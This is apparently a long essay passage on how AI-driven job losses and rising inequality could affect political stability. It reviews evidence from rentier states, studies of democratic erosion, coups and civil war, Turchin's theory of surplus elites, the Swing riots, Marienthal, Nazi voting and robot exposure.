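In Myerson's scenario, nurses and electricians could still strike, and their strikes could be very disruptive. But fewer people would take part in the decisions of large companies and government departments, so fewer could object, leak information or delay an order. Myerson warns that this concentration of power could undermine vital political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, since employers would otherwise have less reason to pay for human skills.

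People may react before this process is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. Large job losses could interrupt that progress, because angry voters and strikers would still have leverage in the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in the meantime, which would make it harder for people to organise a response.

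### The comparison with oil states

Oil offers a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* describes a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract the oil and uses the proceeds to pay security forces. Most citizens produce little of value to the ruler, so the ruler has little incentive to provide education, safety or civil rights. Political scientists call a country that relies on such income a rentier state. Because it hardly taxes its citizens, they also have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money.

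The evidence that oil harms democracy is weaker than the theory suggests. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from 1800 to 2006. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to protect dictators only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and could keep most of the profits.

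If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that owned the data centres could pay for its army without taxing anyone. One that had to tax private AI companies would depend on their owners, who might demand a say in government in return, as taxpayers have done before. That would limit the ruler's power but give no power to people who have lost their jobs.

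Norway shows that oil money need not lead to dictatorship. Norwegian men and women had been voting on equal terms for more than half a century when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. Elected governments later saved much of the revenue in a public wealth fund. This is good evidence that established institutions can survive a windfall. But because Norway still needed its workers and continued to tax their wages heavily, it is weak evidence that those institutions could survive the loss of nearly all paid work.

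The Gulf monarchies come closer to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, while citizens receive public jobs, free healthcare and other benefits. The foreign workers, who have neither citizenship nor votes, receive far less. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. So rulers may keep sharing money with people whose work they don't need, while allowing them little political power. This is easier in Qatar, where citizens are a small minority of the population, than it would be in a country where nearly everyone needed support.

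### Surveillance and the threat of revolt

AI could also weaken the threat of revolt directly. Governments have always had to worry that soldiers and police would refuse to act against people like themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce this risk. Autonomous weapons could replace some of the soldiers and police who might disobey, and better surveillance could let the state stop protests before they grow large enough to matter.

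In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and that the technology reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, contrary to the hope that dictatorships will fall behind in technology.

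But the study covers a state that already had a strong police force and tight control of the media. It measures ordinary protests, which are much smaller than a revolt by a majority without income. The government also still needs obedient police to arrest the protesters that cameras identify. If machines replaced the police too, the few people controlling them would have enormous leverage over the ruler. That could reduce the risk of a mass revolt but make a coup easier.

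### Would votes, pensions and laws be enough?

People keep the vote when they lose their jobs. If most voters had no work, a party that promised to tax owners and pay everyone an income would have an obvious majority. This is the best reason to doubt that the rich in an established democracy would stop sharing, and it does not depend on the threat of revolt.

However, rulers have taken votes away before. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but it removed the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) explains why coups are more likely in very unequal countries. The poor vote for more redistribution there, so the rich have more to gain from a coup, and such countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship. The theory draws on Western Europe and Latin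 America, and it is less informative about rich democracies that have had free elections for generations.

The rich can also leave elections in place and influence the results. Acemoglu's lectures describe a second model in which a small elite buys political influence, for example through lobbying or bribery. When democracy gives citizens more power, the elite spends more to offset it and, in the basic version of the model, gets its way as often as before. It gets its way more often when it has more to gain. By this logic, AI would make owners try harder to control policy at the same time as more people came to depend on that policy. But if the law limits what the elite can do with its money, democracy does make the elite less likely to get its way.

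Pensioners show that people can have political power without working. They vote at higher rates than young adults in most rich democracies, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. But they are a minority, many paid contributions throughout their careers, and workers accept the cost because they expect a pension themselves. Someone who never had a job could not claim to have earned an income through past contributions, and the owners who paid for it would not expect to need it later. People living on such an income would, however, form a much larger voting bloc than pensioners.

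Changing norms can also bring reform when the people seeking it have little leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because society's view of women had changed, since the suffragettes' protests never seriously threatened revolution. But they add that women's votes did not greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor, so men with property had less to lose than they would from a large tax on capital.

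Owners also have a reason to respect the law, because the courts that enforce it protect their shares. A government that could cancel elections could also seize a data centre, and many wealthy people have had property seized by dictators they helped into power. This makes a coup risky for owners, but they can still legally lobby for lower taxes and smaller benefits.

People therefore have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor use a temporary advantage to obtain permanent rights. For workers facing automation, the equivalent would be to obtain those rights before their work loses its value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks for a way to give people economic leverage similar to workers' present power to withhold their labour. Cash payments alone would not provide it, because a government could stop them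 and the recipients would have nothing to withhold in return.

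## Does inequality cause political instability?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that very unequal countries are less stable than equal ones. Researchers have tested this by comparing countries, and the results depend on the kind of instability. Inequality predicts democratic erosion fairly well, in which an elected government gradually weakens the courts, the press and fair elections. It predicts coups less reliably, and inequality between individuals hardly predicts civil war.

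### Unrest and coups

In *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment*, Alesina and Perotti (1996) studied 71 countries from 1960 to 1985. They argued that inequality causes discontent and unrest, and that unrest discourages investment by making the future uncertain. Because instability and investment could affect each other, they estimated an equation for each. More unequal countries were less stable, and less stable countries invested less. If this is right, inequality can reduce growth, and with it owners' future profits, even when nobody overthrows the government.

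However, their main index of instability combines political assassinations, deaths in domestic unrest, successful and failed coups, and whether the country was a dictatorship. Repeated coups and deadly riots can each give a country a bad score, so the index doesn't show which one inequality makes more likely.

Christian Houle distinguished between coups and civil wars in "Why Class Inequality Breeds Coups but Not Civil Wars" (2016). A few officers can carry out a coup, whereas a civil war needs thousands of people willing to organise and fight. Even for coups, other causes seem to matter more than inequality. Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt (2016) tested 66 causes proposed in earlier research and found that the most reliable predictors were slow growth, previous coups and other political violence.

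Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined who overthrew each democracy and why. Fewer than a third of the cases fit the theory's prediction that an elite acts against the mass of the people, and these cases were hardly more common in unequal countries. In several others, a populist who promised more redistribution overthrew the elected government. More often, the conflict cut across classes or divided the elite, for example when part of the army removed a president. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves consider the threat of coups unimportant in established rich democracies.

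### Civil war

Two influential studies found that income inequality had little or no effect on civil war. "Greed and Grievance in Civil War" (Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, 2004) covered 161 countries and 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. Wars were more likely in countries with slow growth, few young men in secondary school and heavy dependence on raw material exports, but not in countries with unequal incomes or landholdings. "Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War" (James Fearon and David Laitin, 2003) covered 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. It also found no clear relationship with income inequality, but the odds of a war starting in a given year were 41% higher in countries with $1,000 less income per person.

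Researchers explain the link between low income and civil war differently, which matters if AI replaces workers. Fearon and Laitin think poor countries have weak armies, weak police and bad roads, so small bands of rebels can survive. Collier and Hoeffler think young men in poor countries give up little pay when they join a rebellion. In the past, countries with high output per person usually had both strong states and well-paid workers, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. A country that had automated most work could have high output and a strong state while many of its young men earned nothing. Such a country would be safe from civil war if Fearon and Laitin are right, but less safe if Collier and Hoeffler are.

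Both studies measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which doesn't show which groups the rich and the poor belong to. A country where every ethnic group has rich and poor members can have the same Gini coefficient as one where nearly all the rich belong to one group and nearly all the poor to another. In the second country, rebels can recruit people who already share a language, a region and a grievance.

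Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output to compare groups around the world from 1991 to 2005. Groups much poorer or much richer than their country's average were more likely to fight the government than groups near the average. In Yugoslavia, for example, rich Slovenia and poor Kosovo both broke away.

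Inequality between ethnic groups may also endanger democracy. Houle argues in *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy* that this inequality gives each group a reason to impose its preferred economic policy through a dictatorship. The danger is greatest when incomes within each group are similar, because members can then agree on what the dictatorship should do.

### Democratic erosion

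Houle's earlier article "Inequality and Democracy" (2009) tested whether class inequality makes democracies fail. It used the capital share in industry to measure inequality, because figures on household incomes were scarce and hard to compare. Democracies with a higher capital share were more likely to collapse into dictatorship, but the capital share did not affect how likely dictatorships were to become democracies. This measure is unusually relevant to AI, which would raise inequality mainly by raising the capital share. But the democracies that collapsed in the twentieth century were mostly poor or middle-income countries, and many fell to coups.

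Elected leaders have since become the greater threat. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They count a democracy as eroding when the limits that voters, journalists and civic groups place on its leader weaken at the same time as those imposed by courts and the legislature. By this definition, they found 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

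Rau and Stokes then estimated that each one-point increase in the Gini coefficient (measured after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100) raises the odds of erosion by about 7%. The third row of the table applies their estimate to a hypothetical increase in US inequality.

| Country | Gini coefficient | Estimated chance that democracy is eroding in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% |
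| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% |
| United States after a ten-point rise | 48.4 | about 15% |
| South Africa | about 62 | 31% |

These figures count every year of erosion, so a nine-year spell counts nine times, and they are not the chances that erosion will begin. New spells began in only a little over 1% of the years that Rau and Stokes studied. In any given year, most very unequal democracies did not start to erode, so inequality is better understood as a vulnerability than as a trigger.

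The relationship between inequality and democratic erosion holds across four sources of inequality data. It also holds when comparing more and less equal years within the same country, so fixed differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, can't explain it. National wealth gives some protection, but less reliably than low inequality does. Older democracies are no safer from erosion than young ones, although they used to be much safer from coups. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicts erosion slightly better than any measure of income does. That share is at a record high in the United States, and AI company stock could raise it further.

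Rau and Stokes suggest two ways inequality could lead to democratic erosion. People who feel left behind lose confidence in courts, legislatures and elections, so a leader can justify attacking these institutions by saying they were corrupt anyway. Inequality also deepens hostility between parties, and voters who despise the other side forgive more from their own. This hostility explains only part of the link, because inequality still predicts erosion after Rau and Stokes account for political polarisation.

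Ansell and Samuels (2018) disagree, and see no clear evidence across countries that inequality damages the quality of democracy. Brazil's democracy did not improve when inequality fell in the 2000s, and Turkey's deteriorated with no apparent change in inequality. They also doubt that the rich have much reason to undermine democracy, since it protects property better than dictatorship does.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Turkey is a counterexample to the claim that democracy deteriorates only when inequality rises, but it fits the claim that long-standing inequality leaves a country open to a leader who wants more power. The erosion that Rau and Stokes describe can happen even if the rich don't want it, because ordinary voters elect the leader. Their study is more persuasive on whether unequal democracies are at greater risk than on whether a recent rise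 in inequality soon leads to erosion.

### Why the link is hard to establish

Political instability can itself change inequality. Wars and revolutions have sometimes destroyed great fortunes, and leaders who weaken democracy may then redistribute income or enrich their friends. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador both eroded democracy, and incomes became more equal under each. Such cases make inequality look less dangerous than it is, because a country can appear fairly equal while its democracy is eroding. Cases where leaders enrich their friends instead make inequality look more dangerous than it is.

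Data on inequality are worst where conflict is most common, since few governments run household surveys during a war. Fearon and Laitin had inequality data for only 108 countries and considered the data poor, so their finding of no clear relationship with conflict doesn't show that inequality has no effect. Surveys also miss much of the income of the very rich, so they could miss much of AI's effect on inequality.

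Repression can hide discontent. A harsh dictatorship may be very unequal and have few protests because people know the police will arrest protesters. A study that measures stability by counting protests will rate it as stable, and the discontent may become visible only when the regime weakens.

The evidence also comes from few cases. Rau and Stokes ran more than 100 versions of their analysis, but all of them use roughly the same 23 spells of democratic erosion, so the results are not independent. Dropping any one case did not change the result, so a single country is unlikely to explain it. Measuring erosion also depends on expert judgements, such as whether a court has become less independent, and some political scientists doubt that these judgements measure changes in democracy accurately.

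People may also not know how unequal their country is. In "Misperceiving Inequality" (2018), Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman analysed a survey from 40 countries that showed people five diagrams of possible societies and asked which looked most like their own. Only 29% picked the diagram closest to the data, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Perceived inequality, unlike actual inequality, was closely related to how much redistribution people wanted and how much conflict they saw between rich and poor.

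If people react to the inequality they perceive, a rise in the Gini coefficient could cause no protest, while a few conspicuous fortunes could cause anger even if the distribution hardly changed. This would make the timing of a political reaction hard to predict. It is still consistent with the link between measured inequality and erosion, since people can feel left behind without knowing anything about the national distribution.

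Quah (2020) argues that upheaval depends more on how well people live, and on whether they expect life to improve, than on the gap between rich and poor. In over 80% of the economies where inequality has risen since 2000, the average income of the poorest half rose too. Mass unemployment without adequate transfers would instead raise inequality while lowering incomes at the bottom, and people may react more strongly to that than they have to recent rises in inequality.

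### Turchin's theory of surplus elites

Revolts need leaders and organisation as well as discontent. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin illustrates this with horses in the United States, whose number fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors replaced them. This caused no political trouble because horses have no social power. American men without college degrees have more power, but they have also lost ground since the 1970s and, in Turchin's view, could do little about it except vote for populists.

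Turchin thinks revolutions happen when falling popular living standards combine with what he calls elite overproduction, meaning more people who want powerful or well-paid positions than there are positions to fill. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who use their education and connections to organise popular discontent against the government. In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin adapts an index from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions:

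political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

The first factor rises when wages fall relative to output per person, and when more people are young and live in cities. The second rises when elites earn less relative to everyone else's average income, and when more of them compete for each post. The third is government debt relative to output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

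Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Wages then fall by a sixth relative to output, which raises the first factor by 20%. If elites' relative income also falls by 10% and the number of candidates per post rises by 25%, the second factor rises by 39%. Together, these changes raise Turchin's index of political stress by two-thirds. But if AI also made the economy grow so fast that government debt fell by 40% relative to output, the index would return to where it started. Few people would expect lower public debt to offset such a large fall in wages and so much more competition for elite posts. The three factors are a useful checklist, but the size of the index means little because Turchin chose to multiply them on theoretical grounds.

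In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev compared the forecast with counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots. They found that both kinds of unrest had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

The forecast deserves some credit, because Turchin published it in advance and few others expected the unrest. But protests also increased in many other parts of the world in the 2010s, including places for which Turchin had calculated no political stress. A stronger test would check whether countries with low stress stayed calm. Turchin also says that high political stress usually leads to a revolution, a civil war or both, which are much more severe than demonstrations and riots. The United States has had neither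 a revolution nor a civil war since the forecast.

Many historians distrust the search for general laws of history, and some doubt that Turchin's data can support any. Daniel Szechi told *Nature* in 2012 that historians know the medieval grain prices of a few towns in southern England in great detail, but not how most ordinary people lived. Goldstone later wrote that he had paid too little attention to ideology. A reader commenting on Turchin's essay quoted him as saying that people take the risks of revolution only if they feel a sense of injustice and have a story in which change is necessary and possible. Turchin conceded to this reader that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages is now falling, though he does not consider age the main cause of instability.

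### Professionals displaced by AI

Turchin expects AI to be more destabilising than earlier machines because it threatens people with advanced degrees, especially young lawyers. The revolutionaries Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates' reported salaries are close to $190,000 and half are close to $60,000, with almost none in between. Many of the lower-paid half owe $160,000 or more for their degrees. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and predicts a "huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade.

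Law graduates' salaries had already split into two groups by 2000, and the disappointment of those in the lower-paid group has not caused a revolution since. AI could greatly increase the number of disappointed people if it closed the better-paid path in law and many other professions at the same time.

*The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), an essay by the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman, helps show which professionals would suffer most. It describes what Milanović calls "homoploutia", in which the same people earn high pay and own a lot of capital. About 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for pay, capital income and total income, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. The American share has risen steadily since the early 1980s.

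The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts this group's capital income at $20,548 a person in 2022, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. An established lawyer or executive with that income can lose a job and still live well, but a recent graduate with debts and no shares cannot. About 60% of American families receive hardly any income from capital. The people whom Turchin expects to become radical therefore have the least to fall back on.

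Milanović and Gilman expect that the same people will no longer hold both the best jobs and much of the capital. That could weaken the position of owners, who could lose allies who know how to run campaigns, courts and government departments. A surgeon with a large share portfolio has a personal interest in low taxes on capital, but if she lost her pay and her savings were running out, she might prefer to tax the owners of AI. Milanovic (2026), in *El nuevo mundo distópico-utópico de la Inteligencia Artificial*, goes further and imagines a future of four classes, from an underclass to "technolords", in which AI has eliminated the middle class and destabilised the most advanced societies.

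There is little sign of mass displacement among professionals so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found weaker employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. However, studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is causing weak hiring there (Leigh 2026, *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*).

Graduates can also lose status without losing their jobs. In one randomised experiment that Leigh describes, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. Employers would then have less reason to pay extra for a degree. Tholen (2026) similarly argues in *From human capital to asset ownership* that AI devalues credentials and lowers the return on education. These changes would help less educated workers who kept their jobs, so AI could frustrate graduates without causing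 the popular misery that Turchin's theory also requires.

### What carries over to a rich democracy

For a rich country where AI raises inequality, the findings on democratic erosion are the most relevant. The United States is one of the eroding democracies in Rau and Stokes's data, even though it is rich and its democracy is old. The studies of coups and civil wars are less relevant because most of those events happened in poorer countries with weaker governments. Inequality between groups could still become dangerous if AI enriched a few regions or ethnic groups and impoverished others. But if AI replaced professionals everywhere, it would divide people mainly by what they own rather than by region or ethnicity.

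In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, rather than mass unemployment, but warns that redistribution from labour to capital could still bring social unrest and challenges to democracy. Rich countries have already been through something similar to this milder case, so past evidence is a better guide to it than to a collapse of paid work.

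If nearly all income came from capital and governments redistributed none of it, the US Gini coefficient for income could approach the present figure for wealth, 75 on the same scale. Rau and Stokes's formula would then put the chance of erosion at about 52%, but no country in their data is that unequal, so the number is little more than a guess. Because they measure inequality after taxes and benefits, generous transfers would lower the predicted risk. The data can't show whether transfers would still lower the risk if most voters lived on them, since no democracy has been in that position.

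Democratic erosion would affect owners differently. Left-wing leaders who erode democracy sometimes redistribute income, and right-wing ones such as Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi have favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. But a leader who controls the courts can also protect selected companies. Politically connected owners might therefore gain from erosion while others lost, so owners would not necessarily unite to prevent it.

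## How have people who lost their work acted politically?

In studies of particular places and elections, people who had lost their work entirely were often less rebellious than people who still worked but were getting poorer. This casts doubt on the claim that mass unemployment would end in revolt. Such studies give a better idea of who riots, who votes for extremists and who gives up on politics than national inequality statistics, which can't identify these groups.

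### Threshing machines in England

The clearest case of machines causing unrest is the Swing riots, which frightened some British voters into supporting the Reform Act of 1832. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, used to provide up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker five times as productive, and a water-powered one ten times. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

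Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes. They located threshing machines through farm surveys and old newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farm sales. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine on record and in 13.6% of the others.

This gap could understate the effect, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soil, so soil affected where machines were used for reasons unrelated to the mood of local labourers. Parishes on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes on light soil, and fewer riots. Before 1830, the two kinds of parish had similar levels of unrest.

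By this method, each additional machine on record led to about 6.5 more riots, which is too many to attribute to one machine. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine probably represents several others. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, the effect would be roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

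Machines were only one cause of the riots. The harvest had been poor, the poor relief system was under strain, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth told the American Economic Association that, as with a wildfire, there is always something to set off a riot, and the real question is why conditions allowed it to spread.

In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, where labourers could more easily find other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep. Both findings rest on simple correlations, so they are less certain than the main result.

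The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which were later commuted. The riots may still have harmed landowners in the long run. *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 working-paper version of the study, reported that the adoption of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas with riots. The published article omits this finding, so the finding is weak evidence that rioters held back automation for long.

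### Resignation in Marienthal

A century later, the Austrian village of Marienthal reacted very differently. It lay south of Vienna and depended on one textile mill, which closed by 1930. Unemployment affected about three-quarters of its families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The village seemed a likely place for a revolt. The history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes it as a stronghold of the Social Democrats and the trade unions, with workers' clubs, a workers' library and eager readers of left-wing newspapers.

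Austrian socialists disagreed about whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. According to Marcus, in *Austria*, their party's leader, Otto Bauer, suggested studying the village of Marienthal to settle the matter. From November 1931, a team under the psychologist Paul Lazarsfeld collected clothes for the villagers, ran sewing and gymnastics classes, and helped organise the local political groups. This let the researchers observe people without arriving as reporters. They also gathered household accounts, records of meals, diaries and children's Christmas lists.

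In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) found apathy among people who had lost their work. They stopped reading the newspaper even when it was free, and resigned from political organisations even when membership cost nothing. Library loans fell by half, although people had more time to read. Conflict became personal, as neighbours denounced one another to the authorities more often each year. The children's Christmas wishes were worth 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children from nearby villages with less unemployment.

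Lazarsfeld's team sorted the villagers by attitude. The 14% they called "unbroken" still made plans and had an average income of 34 schillings a month. The 47% they called "resigned" had 30 schillings, and the 39% they called "broken" had 23. Low income may have caused despair, or the people who had been out of work longest may have been both more worn down and poorer, because unemployment relief shrank over time. Lazarsfeld considered resignation a temporary phase that depended on relief continuing, and he expected physical and mental collapse to follow it, not revolt.

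Marienthal was one village and can't settle the question for a whole country. Most people there had no employer left to strike against and few working neighbours to resent, and Lazarsfeld wanted similar studies of places where only part of the community was out of work. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2021) argues that readers have largely overlooked the study's origins in Austrian Marxism. If anything, those origins make the result more credible, since many socialists would have preferred to find a revolutionary spirit.

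Apathy can still endanger democracy. Austria's government shut down parliament in 1933 and began to rule by decree. In February 1934, part of the Social Democrats' militia fought the army, but the party's call for a general strike failed. Unemployed people cannot strike, and workers who fear losing their jobs are reluctant to.

### Who voted for Hitler

In Germany, the number of unemployed workers rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, while the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% to 37%. These figures don't show that the unemployed elected Hitler, although many people have concluded that they did. *Climate of Hate* reviews some older studies that linked unemployment to Nazi success, but an area can have many unemployed people and many Nazi voters without these being the same people.

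The ballot was secret, so there is no record of how the unemployed voted. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) estimated how they voted from census data and election results for 681 districts. A district's totals give a certain range for how many members of a group voted for the Nazis. For example, if a district had 635 Nazi votes and 247 domestic employees, then between 0 and 247 of those employees voted for the Nazis. Because such ranges are often wide, King and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the most likely number within them. They did this separately for Protestant and Catholic areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

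King and colleagues found that the unemployed supported the Nazis less than the average voter did. The unemployed turned mostly to the Communists or, in Protestant areas, to the Social Democrats. The strongest Nazi support came from a group the researchers call the working poor, which included shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and other self-employed people, as well as domestic employees and relatives who helped in family businesses. The slump had cut their incomes, but few of them were likely to become unemployed, and they gained little from unemployment benefits. The Communists also threatened to take their property. The Nazis promised to protect private property and revive business.

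The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the groups. For self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment, the model estimates a Nazi share of over 90% in July 1932. That is hard to believe, since nearly a fifth of all eligible Germans didn't vote or chose minor parties. King and colleagues also can't explain why self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment apparently supported the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party.

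The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Their share of the vote fell to 33% in November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor nearly three months later. Mass unemployment still helped Hitler, because it discredited the governing parties and strengthened the Communists, whom property owners feared.

The new regime abolished free trade unions and left most companies in private hands, but it drove Jewish owners out of their businesses.

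### Spending cuts and unrest

A government's response to a slump can matter as much as the slump. Heinrich Brüning, German chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared these measures with Nazi votes in about a hundred cities and a thousand districts. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher (a typical gap between one place and the average), the Nazi vote was a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. Local unemployment made little consistent difference after accounting for spending.

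A collapsing local economy could have caused both a city's spending cuts and its votes. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore used differences in how much cities had relied on central government transfers before the slump. When Berlin reduced transfers, the cities that had relied on them most lost the most money, whatever the state of their economies. The estimated effect was about the same, and it also appeared when they compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border.

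Cuts to health and welfare had the largest effect on the Nazi vote. Both death rates and the Nazi vote rose more in places with deeper cuts, which suggests that hardship was part of the reason. But the effect was stronger in rural areas and in places with many self-employed people and few industrial workers. This matches King and colleagues' finding that the Nazis gained most from people who had become poorer without losing their jobs.

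Having someone to blame may have added to the effect. Doerr (2020) studied how the 1931 failure of Danatbank, a large bank, affected 205 German towns. Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on the head of the bank, who was Jewish. Incomes fell by 14% in the average town, and by 6 to 8 percentage points more in towns that depended on the bank. The Nazis' vote share also rose by up to 2.5 percentage points more in those towns between 1930 and 1932.

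Other countries had mass unemployment in the 1930s without a comparable turn to extremism. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* compares elections across countries and finds that the vote for right-wing parties that wanted to overthrow the system rose after several years of poor growth, but not after only one or two bad years. The rise was particularly likely where the voting system made it easy for small parties to win seats. By this evidence, AI job losses would carry much less political risk if the economy recovered quickly than if it went into a long decline.

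In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of national output, and about 4 when it cut by 5% or more. Tax rises made hardly any difference.

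The size of the effect is uncertain. After allowing for economic growth and other factors, a spending cut of 2.5% of output was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people. When Ponticelli and Voth used only the part of each cut that neighbouring countries' earlier policies could predict, the estimate was 1.7, about ten times as high. They think the smaller estimate is too low because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. Both estimates link cuts to more unrest, and most of the additional incidents were strikes, demonstrations and riots rather than attempts to seize power.

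Many of the people who protested against cuts had jobs. In 1995 French civil servants and public utility workers went on strike within weeks of the government announcing spending cuts. They had unions, and they could stop trains and close offices. Mass job losses from AI could provoke such groups indirectly. If tax receipts fell as they do in the Citrini memo and the government responded by cutting pay and services, it would anger people who still had their jobs.

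### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots offer a more recent test, in democracies with extensive welfare states. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between the late 1990s and 2016. A person's current job is a poor guide to the harm robots have done them, because someone who lost factory work may now drive a taxi. The researchers therefore estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread. They combined this estimate with measures of how easily machines can do that job and how fast the person's country was installing robots.

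Three researchers at Bocconi University found that people with high exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. They estimated that a person at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 25th. That gap is large because average support for the radical right was only about 5%, although most people with high exposure still voted for other parties. The gap remained after accounting for attitudes to immigration, traditional values and globalisation.

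Countries might install robots for reasons that also affect voting. An earlier working paper by Anelli and the same colleagues addressed this by using the pace of robot adoption in other countries. It also linked exposure to robots with worse economic conditions, lower satisfaction with democracy and less confidence among people that they can influence politics. That loss of confidence resembles the resignation in Marienthal, so the same exposure may lead some people to support a radical party and others to stop voting.

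In "Political Machinery" (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 US presidential election in areas with more exposure to robots, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won those three states by about 78,000 votes combined, so almost any factor that moved a few voters could have decided the result. Like the older work on Germany, the study compares areas, so it can't show that the workers displaced by robots were the ones who voted for Trump.

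### Why not vote for redistribution?

Some workers want higher taxes on owners when machines enrich those owners at workers' expense. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2019) found that people in 17 European countries were more in favour of redistribution if their jobs were easier to automate. But people choose a party for many reasons, and several of these can lead people who lose out from automation to support the radical right.

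Many of these voters want their work and status back more than they want benefits. Thomas Kurer argues in "The Declining Middle" (2020) that right-wing populists draw support more from workers who feel they are losing social status than from people who have become poor. German shopkeepers in 1932 were in a similar position. A party that promises to restore an industry offers such people more respect than one that promises a monthly payment.

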